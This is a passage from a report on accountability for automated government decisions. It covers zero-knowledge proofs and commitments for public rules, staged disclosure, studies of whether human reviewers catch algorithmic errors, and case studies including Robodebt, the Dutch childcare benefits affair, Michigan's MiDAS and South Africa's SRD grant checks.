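4. Anna, or a tenants' group on her behalf, runs a program that checks the proof. If every claimant's proof refers to the same A, the agency has used the same rule for all of them.
5. If Anna sues, the court can order the agency to hand over the rule and its key. The court runs the public formula and sees whether it produces the string in the gazette.

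The random key prevents someone who knows the rest of the file from finding the threshold by trying every value from 0.01 to 0.99 until the string matches.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of proving that someone meets an eligibility threshold of $30,000. The checker knows the threshold and learns only whether the person meets it.

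Many proof systems let a checker verify a calculation without seeing it. They turn each step into an equation and combine the equations into a polynomial. A false calculation gives a different polynomial from the correct one, and two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the checker tests one point chosen at random from 2⁶¹ possibilities, a false calculation passes less than once in a quadrillion attempts. The system also mixes in random values so that the answers do not reveal the secret numbers.

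An agency could leave out steps 3 and 4 and publish only commitments. This would take little effort, and a court could still check later whether the agency had changed its rule. But the agency might have sealed a meaningless file, or might pretend to lose the key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then assume the worst about the contents. With the zero-knowledge proof, Anna knows from the start that the envelope contains a working rule.

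### What the proof leaves open

None of this shows that the rule is lawful. If an agency sealed a rule that wrongly counted severance pay as regular income, it could still prove to every refused claimant that it had applied the same rule to all of them. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method establishes what they call "procedural regularity", meaning that an agency announced its rules in advance and applied them consistently. They leave it to courts and other overseers to unseal the rule and compare it with the law.

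The proof also doesn't show that the data are correct. If the register has the wrong address for Anna, the agency can still prove that it correctly calculated her score from that address. In the visa lottery, the State Department could add invented applicants and give their visas to people it favoured. Preventing this requires additional methods, such as those developed for secure voting. The proof doesn't cover what an official does with the score either.

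An agency can prove some substantive properties, for example that Anna's score would be the same if she were a man, or that the model never uses nationality. But, as with test claims, somebody has to think of the property first.

Verifying a decision without revealing the underlying data is also harder when the decision depends on human judgement. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, consider an AI system that assesses from medical records whether someone is fit to work at heights. A doctor has to judge whether the records support the conclusion, and that judgement is not part of any formula. They prove that no general method can verify every claim of this kind while keeping the underlying data hidden, however much time the checker has. Roughly, the checker may have to question the outside judge, and the questions can reveal the hidden data.

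The proposed solution is for the doctor to sign each answer digitally. The system can then prove that signed answers support its conclusion without showing the records. This requires trusting the doctor instead, who sees the questions and must sign only honest answers. A disability benefit could work this way. The result does not affect Anna's fraud score, which is an ordinary calculation.

### From a fraud score to a language model

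Making a proof is slow, even though checking it is quick. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) estimates that general-purpose methods need 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as running the program itself. This hardly matters for a score with a few factors, because if the calculation takes a millionth of a second, the proof takes a second at most.

Many agencies use larger models built from decision trees. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents a way to prove that a developer trained such a model correctly on a particular dataset, without revealing the data or the model. The method requires a modified version of the common XGBoost software, whose accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's. An agency could use such a proof to show that it had not adjusted the model by hand after training, but not that the dataset was fair.

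Language models require billions of calculations for each word. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose proof method that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of one) for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a letter of 500 tokens would take about 15 days. Specialised methods are much faster. Xia and colleagues report one that handles a 2,048-token input to a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. They also report a vendor's system that proves 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, which would prove the letter in about ten seconds. They warn that these comparisons are rough because the figures come from different hardware and security levels.

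The vendor's figure is hard to reconcile with *Beyond Training* (2026), which in September still rated these proofs as needing research and development because of their cost. None of the four vendors it examined offered them. The technology may have improved faster than vendors have adopted it.

Faster checks sacrifice some secrecy or certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the system commits to its whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds, while a full proof for the same kind of model takes 388 seconds. The system then reveals only a sampled part of the calculation, but the checker still sees some of the model's weights. Special chips that certify what they have run are also fast, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer.

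Even a perfect proof would establish only that a certain model produced a certain text. It would help detect a supplier that secretly switched to a cheaper model, but it would not show that the answer was correct. The most practical step for agencies is probably to publish cryptographic commitments to their rules, models and prompts now, and to add proofs where the calculation is small.

### Showing each audience what it needs

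Most of these objections support withholding only some information from some people. Staged access means showing different parts of the logic to different audiences. Colombia's Corte Constitucional, in *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025), gave a principle for deciding who should see each part. Under it, public bodies should aim for maximum disclosure and, in each case, look for the measure that gives the most access without disproportionate harm to other rights.

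For Anna's agency, which has both an eligibility program and a fraud model, the stages might look like this.

| Who | What they see | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | The eligibility rules and their code, the fraud model's factors, results by group, and a commitment to each version in use | No conditions; the fraud model's weights and threshold follow once the agency has replaced the model |
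| **The person affected** | Her data, her result, the reasons, and what would have changed the result | Free and in plain language |
| **Researchers and journalists** | The current weights and threshold, and a copy of the system to test with invented claims | They may publish their findings but not the weights |
| **Auditors and regulators** | Everything, including the training data and security-sensitive code | They may run their own tests and challenge any claim of secrecy |
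| **Courts** | Whatever the case requires, including the keys to the commitments | They decide disputes about what others may see |

Everyone can see the eligibility code, because claimants who learn the rules can use them only in ways the law intends. The agency can release the fraud threshold later, when a new model has replaced the old one. By then the threshold is of little use to cheats, but people whom the old model wrongly selected can still use it to complain. A fixed release date also prevents the agency from extending the secrecy out of habit.

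Commitments let people at each stage of disclosure check that they are seeing the same system. An auditor can check that the file she receives matches the string published in the gazette, so the agency can't pass off a cleaned-up version as the one it used in Anna's case. When the weights become public years later, anyone can make the same comparison.

Someone other than the agency should decide which researchers get access, because the agency would be tempted to leave out its critics. If the confidentiality terms require researchers to ask the agency before they publish a fault, the public gains very little from the arrangement in the third row of the table.

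The scheme also depends on an independent auditor having access to what is kept secret. The Colombian digital rights group Karisma (2025) reports that the national planning department designs, runs and controls Sisbén and keeps its classification algorithm confidential. An agency in that position can describe its secrecy as one stage of the scheme, but without such an auditor, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the secret part is correct.

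## Do operating officials notice the system's errors?

Those who favor letting officials supervise the systems they operate assume that officials notice when a system is wrong. Supporters of outside supervision doubt this. Researchers can test part of this assumption by giving people a wrong recommendation, with enough information to recognize the error, and counting how many follow it. The answer also matters in law, because people may have fewer safeguards if an official took part in the decision.

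### What British law asks of the official who signs

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, has covered significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. The authority must tell people about such a decision, let them comment on and contest it, and give them access to a human who can intervene. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

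If Anna lived in Britain, her rights under Article 22C would therefore depend on whether her caseworker's confirmation counted as meaningful involvement.

An older duty may help her. Lord Diplock held in the Tameside case that a minister must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information he needs to answer it. In 1976 the newly elected council of Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, instead of replacing them with comprehensive schools. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the original plan, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate and he doubted that the council could select the pupils in time. The House of Lords ruled against him. He knew about the threat, but had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

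Huq argues that this duty of inquiry also applies when officials rely on AI, and that they must look into the system as well as the case. Anna's agency would have to ask whether its program was suitable for claims like hers and how reliable it was. The more the agency relied on the program's recommendations, the more it would have to find out about it.

The duty is not very demanding, though, because courts let authorities decide how much to investigate and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The High Court confirmed this in 2014, in a dispute about the reburial of Richard III. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, questions whether the test is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information about a system's reliability becomes essential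 once an authority depends on the system.

The agency could meet this duty through careful testing, even if its caseworkers never noticed an error. If it has done little testing and relies on caseworkers to catch errors, it needs some reason to believe they can.

### When the advice contradicts the evidence

For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

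If people trusted computers too much, the group advised by an algorithm should have followed the prediction more often than the other group. It did not do so in either experiment, the first with 605 citizens and the second with 904. The experiments therefore found no special deference to algorithms, but they don't show that people resist bad advice, because participants could have accepted it equally often from both sources.

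The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it was about equally strong for algorithmic and human advice. Reviewers who behave like this will correct a system's mistakes about some people but not others. If the system learned from past decisions by people with the same prejudices, the uncorrected mistakes may be the most common ones.

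In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal. Civil servants may instead differ from other citizens, or may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

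Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. So an experienced officer may well reject bad advice, but may also reject good advice that contradicts a prejudice. Adding an explanation did not affect their trust.

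### Reviewers who follow a biased system only half the time

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The participants were 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany, so the results may not carry over fully to public officials. In each of twelve rounds, they chose between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

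One group chose without help. Another had recommendations from a "generic" AI system that used gender and nationality, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. A third had recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored both.

Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. The fair system removed this preference, while the generic one turned it into discrimination against women and also led to discrimination against Italians. Participants were equally likely to follow either system.

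Yet participants did not follow either system very often. A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers therefore call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

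People who often ignore a system can still adopt its bias, because a weak influence has a large total effect if it always pushes the same way. Suppose an AI system recommends the man in each of 10,000 choices between a man and an equally qualified woman. If the reviewers would otherwise have no preference and follow it 55% of the time, they will choose 5,500 men and 4,500 women. An agency that looked only at how often its staff overrode the system would see 4,500 overrides and might conclude that supervision was working well.

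In other conditions people follow AI much more closely. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants showed little bias when they chose applicants without help, but followed a severely biased AI system about 90% of the time. The experiment used AI-written résumés and simulated recommendations. The gap between 55% and 90% is a reason not to apply any single figure to a benefit office.

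### Wrong answers about food aid

Language models' errors can be harder to notice because their wrong answers can read as well as their right ones. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) tested a language model with staff at Ireland's central bank. It improved the quality of their answers by 17% in a task with documents but reduced it by 12% in a task with data. The staff in the second task evidently did not make up for the tool's weaknesses.

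The most detailed recent experiment, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), concerns food aid in the United States. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers, who had four years' experience on average, help people apply for many kinds of benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions on the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a doctor. The researchers based the questions on real mistakes by government offices, and experts checked the answers.

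A control group of 31 caseworkers answered the questions alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question and averaged 70%. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

Gosciak and colleagues studied the effect of wrong suggestions by looking at 35 questions for which some caseworkers had received one. The table shows how many answers were correct.

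| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| **Medium** | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| **Hard** | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| **All 35** | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone relying on human review. Three-quarters of the caseworkers could answer the easy questions on their own, but most of them got the answer wrong after seeing a wrong suggestion.

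The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions like these and gets 850 right, which is about how accurate the caseworkers' real chatbot was. At the rates in the table, the caseworkers would correct about 28 of its 150 mistakes, though they would have got 57 of those 150 questions right without it. They would also replace about 230 of its correct answers with wrong ones. They would answer about 650 questions correctly, compared with 380 alone and 850 for the chatbot. These 35 questions were harder than average, so the sums do not predict results in a real office, but they show that a tool can make officials more accurate even when they supervise it poorly.

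The caseworkers were poor judges of their chatbot's accuracy. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and this share hardly varied with the chatbot's quality. Some caseworkers tended to agree with it and others did not, whether or not it was right.

The experiment was artificial. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, whereas a real caseworker could check the manual, and nobody lost food aid because of a wrong answer. Also, 37% of participants failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results, arguing that caseworkers are often distracted at work too.

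### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

Evidence from real work is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county's model gives each report a score from 1 to 20, and workers need a supervisor's approval to close the highest-scoring reports without an investigation. A technical fault made the program miscalculate some scores, so researchers could study how workers reacted to errors that arose in normal use.

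*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the workers saw with the scores the program should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation if the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The Allegheny hotline workers had information that did not depend on the score, because they had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's history. Anna's caseworker may see only the income figure that the program calculated, in which case nothing on the screen looks wrong. The hotline workers had also practised making judgements about families before the county introduced the model.

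A second study found that child welfare workers corrected more than technical errors. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of decisions. If the county had followed the model alone, the share of reports it investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points between Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, they described considering the whole situation, including factors the model could not account for. The comparison is hypothetical, since the county never let the model decide alone, and a smaller gap does not prove that each decision was better for the child.

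Neither study was a randomised experiment, and the workers did not catch every wrong score.

### How a human reviewer can make a bad system acceptable

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a computer, some require that officials remain free to disagree with it, and some require their involvement to be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that research gives little support for this assumption.

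Green argues, more originally, that such policies can do harm even if the reviewers try their best. An agency that wants to use an unreliable model would normally have to show that the model is good enough. If the law requires a human reviewer, the agency can instead answer that an official checks every case. This reassures critics, and the agency introduces a system it could not otherwise have justified. Allegheny County, for instance, has said that its model supports its workers' judgement and does not replace it. Studies of the county's hotline give that answer some support, but few agencies that say the same have such evidence.

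If Anna's refusal becomes a scandal, the agency can blame the caseworker who confirmed it, even though she did not choose the program, could not see its rules and had forty cases to get through. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Finland's law reduces this danger by placing official liability on the people who approve and monitor a system's rules.

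The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) similarly warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself produce better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only if it was approved. Under these rules, Anna's agency would have had to run a trial, perhaps by slipping fifty wrong refusals into its caseworkers' normal work and counting how many they caught.

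Agencies still have reason to keep human review. A caseworker who catches one error in five helps the people in those cases, and an appeal to a person may be a claimant's only chance to explain something the form did not cover. Green objects to counting the reviewer as a safeguard without measuring what she catches. His remedy has a weakness, though. The agency would write the justification, and officials who want a system can usually find a favourable study, so much would depend on who examined the justification.

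### Would training, time and known error rates help?

Defenders of human review reply that officials miss errors because most agencies have not trained them, given them enough time or told them how often the system is wrong. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with training and regular monitoring of results.

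The evidence on training is mixed. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of decades of research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects both experts and beginners and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. But the kind of training seems to matter. In an experiment with 24 people running a simulated industrial plant, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some of them experience the system's failures during training. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough.

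Warnings alone seem to be less effective. The Joint Research Centre had told participants that the generic system used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the fair one. The 13 professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, so some may have recognised the bias but not thought it was their job to correct it. A course on how algorithms work would not change that, although a clear instruction from the employer might.

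More time should help officials notice errors, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation worst when other tasks compete for their attention. In Los Angeles, caseworkers with a chatbot spent a median of 37 seconds on each question, about the same as those without one, so they did not take extra time to check its suggestions. If Anna's caseworker spent ten minutes checking each of her forty refusals, she would need six hours and forty minutes, nearly her whole working day. An agency that bought the program to save staff time will not readily pay for that.

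Error rates can mislead if they are too general. If an agency tells its staff that the system is right 95% of the time, a sensible caseworker who thinks she is right less often than that will accept all of its results and catch none of its errors. It would help her more to know that the system is wrong in half of all claims from people who have just lost their jobs. She could then read those claims closely, though an agency that knew this could also correct the rule.

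Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing users the chatbot's overall accuracy or quoting the exact policy behind each answer, and they are now testing quotations. A quotation could let a caseworker verify an answer in seconds, but it would not have helped with Anna's claim if the quoted policy was wrong about severance pay.

Agencies have no error rate to give for some of the tools their staff use. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people involved with AI in British public services. Several said that council staff were secretly using ChatGPT and similar tools, and pasting confidential case notes into them. Managers who don't know that staff use these tools can't train them to check the output.

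Changing the order of work looks more promising. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), people relied less on a computer's wrong advice when they had to think first, for example by giving their own answer before seeing the computer's, but they liked this way of working least. Answering first would suit a hotline worker who has just spoken to a caller, but a caseworker who assessed every claim before seeing the program's result would be doing the work the program was supposed to save.

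### From single cases to the whole system

All these studies concern officials checking individual cases rather than whole systems, so they provide little evidence about whether a system owner or an agency's quality unit can check a whole system. These people have more time and better data than a caseworker, but they also have more to lose if the system is found to be faulty.

Even if caseworkers miss most errors, their decisions can help reveal a fault in the system if the agency counts how often they overturn refusals. Suppose caseworkers at Anna's agency review 2,000 refusals a month, of which 100 are wrong because the claimant received severance pay. The caseworkers overturn only 15 of these. They also overturn 95 of the other 1,900, or 5%, for various reasons. This protects claimants poorly, because 85 people a month still wrongly lose their benefit. But a system owner who compared the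 two groups would see that caseworkers overturn refusals three times as often when the claimant received severance pay, and would have good reason to check the income rule.

For this to work, caseworkers must record why they overturned each refusal, and somebody must sort the records by reason. The total alone would not reveal the fault, since 110 overturned refusals out of 2,000 is only 5.5%. The system owner must also be willing to act on the pattern, and some organisations have ignored much clearer warnings.

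## Who found the faults in deployed systems, and who stopped them?

A government lawyer warned in 2014 that Robodebt, Australia's planned scheme for raising welfare debts automatically, might not comply with the law. The government still ran it until November 2019. Amsterdam tested its own welfare model, found that it treated some groups unfairly and dropped it after a three-month pilot. The two cases support opposite views on whether agencies can be trusted to correct their own systems. The Dutch childcare benefits affair, Michigan's unemployment-fraud program and South Africa's automated checks on a poverty grant help explain why the outcomes were so different.

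### Robodebt began with a legal warning

In Australia, a person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, wanted to find people who had reported too little income. It took each person's yearly pay from tax office records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their pay for every fortnight.

Suppose Tom earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses his job and claims benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. The program spreads his earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, and so calculates that he failed to report A$13,000 while he was on benefits. He has a chance to prove otherwise, and if he can't, the department demands money back. The scheme covered pay as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so he might need payslips that were five years old.

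Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That year, Human Services compared averaged debts with debts its staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed. Macdonald's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023) recounts that an assistant director there had reservations because nobody had tested the idea with "policy, legal or external stakeholders".

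But the scheme was expected to save about A$1 billion through 866,857 checks. Social Services insisted that parliament would have to change the law first. The Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported on Robodebt in 2023, found that Human Services responded by removing any mention of averaging from the minister's brief. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging either, and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed". The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

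Social Services was in effect a second reviewer and found the legal fault, but it had no power to block the scheme. Once the wording had changed, some of its officials may have believed the problem was gone.

### How the departments dealt with the Ombudsman

By the end of 2016 critics were publicly calling the debts inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who is independent of both departments, opened an investigation early in 2017. The Royal Commission made these findings about how Social Services responded:

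1. At a meeting on 16 January, two senior officials did not mention the 2014 legal advice.
2. After the investigation had begun, the department obtained a new legal advice that supported the scheme. It was wrong, and its author had written it under pressure.
3. The department sent the Ombudsman both advices in one document and explained that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, which was false.
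4. It withheld the instructions it had given its lawyer in 2014, which would have exposed the false explanation.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission adds that the department's answer to the Ombudsman's first request left out the 2014 advice. It found that one of the two officials, a deputy secretary, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other official of corrupt conduct, along with three more of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, partly because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

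A former senior Human Services official readily admitted to the inquiry that the department had tried to shape the Ombudsman's report. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) describes evidence that the department's senior figures "effectively co-wrote" it.

The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 did not call the scheme unlawful, and Human Services, which had paused it in January, restarted it. The Royal Commission found that the report's silence and lack of clarity had given Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy", as The Canberra Times reported. It also criticised the acting Ombudsman for not getting outside legal advice or recommending that anyone else get it. His office had the 2014 advice by then, though with a false explanation attached. The office was independent of the departments but relied on them to explain the law, when it could have asked a lawyer of its own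 whether Human Services was allowed to work out fortnightly income from a yearly total.

People could also challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From 2017, some of its members held that averaged income did not prove a debt. Human Services accepted these rulings in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not normally publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same problem could not cite them.

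The scheme ended only after legal aid lawyers took test cases to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. Two months later the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Albanese's government statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims, which probably includes people who received a demand but never paid.

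The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that a body have the power to audit automated decisions. Officials would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, who would log all contacts with the department under investigation. Each department's legal division would be in charge of the department's answers to the Ombudsman, but that may not help much if the lawyers are under the same pressure as the one who wrote the 2017 advice.

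The anti-corruption commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations about the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's office has become blunter, and in 2025 it called the automatic cancellation of job seekers' payments unlawful.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to choose which applications its staff should examine. Separate fraud teams investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of parents who used them. If parents could not prove that they had paid a small part of the costs themselves, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

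The model caused only part of the harm. The harshest rule, repayment in full, came from how officials read the law. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted that reading until October 2019, so parents who took their cases to an independent court often lost.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo about parents who had used one agency in Eindhoven. She concluded that the authority had treated them wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the same parents' cases and also recommended compensation, but he could not order it and the authority did not pay.

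The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept bringing cases. From 2018, reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few members of parliament also pressed the government for documents. A committee of experts recommended compensation for the Eindhoven parents in November 2019. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

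The Dutch data protection authority had stronger powers than the Ombudsman, but it began its investigation only after the press reports. In July 2020 it found that the tax authority had unlawfully kept data on the second nationality of Dutch citizens. It also found that the model's use of Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor was discriminatory. By then the tax authority had stopped using nationality in the model. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in December 2021, nearly five years after Palmen's memo.

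### Michigan's automatic accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a program that compared people's claims with their employers' records. If the two did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. Like Robodebt, it could spread a person's earnings evenly over weeks in which they had not worked. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

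Legal aid lawyers were among the first to see the pattern, because client after client had received the same accusation without being asked anything. It is less clear what the agency's own staff knew. The agency gained from the accusations, since the fund that received its penalties grew from about $3 million to more than $150 million in five years.

Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and that August the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide on fraud by itself. Under pressure from the lawsuit and a member of Congress, the agency later reviewed its earlier findings. Of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong, bringing the total number of wrong findings to about 44,000.

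The lower error rate does not prove that the staff halved the number of mistakes, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. But 44% of fraud findings were still wrong when officials took part, so their involvement was a weak safeguard. Some victims waited until 2022 for a $20 million settlement, which came after the state's highest court ruled that they could claim damages.

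### South Africa's checks on a poverty grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults with little or no income. From April 2022 people could apply only online. A program looks applicants up in government databases, such as those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, and checks with their banks how much money they received that month. If the total is above R624, it refuses the grant. A woman whose brother sends her R700 towards their mother's funeral would lose her grant for the month. Anna's program made the same mistake with her severance pay.

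The government had early warning of the errors. In October 2021, a university research unit and a team at the National Treasury reported that the unemployment data were one to two years old. They estimated that the checks wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible applicants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. They inferred this from the age of the data and the rate at which people change jobs, and did not count actual mistakes. The social security agency had also described the bank check in its own reports as a "blunt instrument".

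Grant approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the new digital process. But the same regulations also cut the income limit to R350, so the process cannot explain all of the fall. The government raised the limit to R624 after another lawsuit.

People refused by the program could appeal but could not submit new evidence, so the woman in the example could not show what the R700 was for. According to the campaigners who challenged the system, the databases were wrong in 33% of cases and 99% of appeals failed (Roberts, 2026). An agency that looked only at successful appeals would have concluded that its program made hardly any mistakes.

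The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants took the government to court in 2023. By the hearing, both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, High Court judge Twala (2025) ruled that the database and bank checks were unconstitutional. He defined "income" as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. He also required the agency to accept applications at its offices and new evidence on appeal. In his view, the government had kept using the checks to reduce the number of recipients and cut costs.

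The Treasury argued that no other method could verify income as reliably on this scale, and that a wider right of appeal would correct wrong refusals. It also has a real budget problem. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the government estimated at the appeal hearing that complying with the judgment could cost up to R139 billion a year. That figure covers the entire order, which also calls for a plan to raise the grant and the income limit. These arguments support checking people's income somehow, but they do not explain why the agency kept using databases it knew were out of date.

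The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). An appeal normally suspends an order of this kind in South Africa, so the campaigners' victory has probably changed little for applicants so far. About 8 million people receive the grant, but the government has estimated that 18.3 million have incomes low enough to qualify.

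### Amsterdam drops its own model

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a machine-learning model that scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. The city hoped it would be fairer than its caseworkers and lead to fewer investigations. Its 15 factors did not include nationality or sex.

When the city tested the model on past cases, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers gave some training cases more weight and others less, and the difference largely disappeared. The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in the spring of 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women too often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did, without being better at finding real problems. The city ended the project that November.

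Outsiders had some influence. The city consulted academics and a consulting firm, and a council representing welfare recipients had opposed the model from the start. But nobody ordered Amsterdam to stop. It had set the model's goals before the pilot, measured the results and accepted them. It also gave journalists detailed access to the project afterwards, which is the main reason people elsewhere know about it.

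Stopping the model was fairly cheap for Amsterdam. The city had spent roughly half a million euros on it, would lose no savings by ending it, and faced few possible compensation claims. The aldermen also clearly remembered the national childcare scandal. Australia's ministers, by contrast, would have had to give up a promised A$1 billion to stop their system.

### What the five cases have in common

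| System | Who knew early | Who could have stopped it | What ended it | How long it took | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** (simple formula) | Lawyers and staff in two departments, 2014 | The departments, their ministers or a court | Court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice | About five years from the first legal advice | 381,000 paid; the government counts over 500,000 victims |
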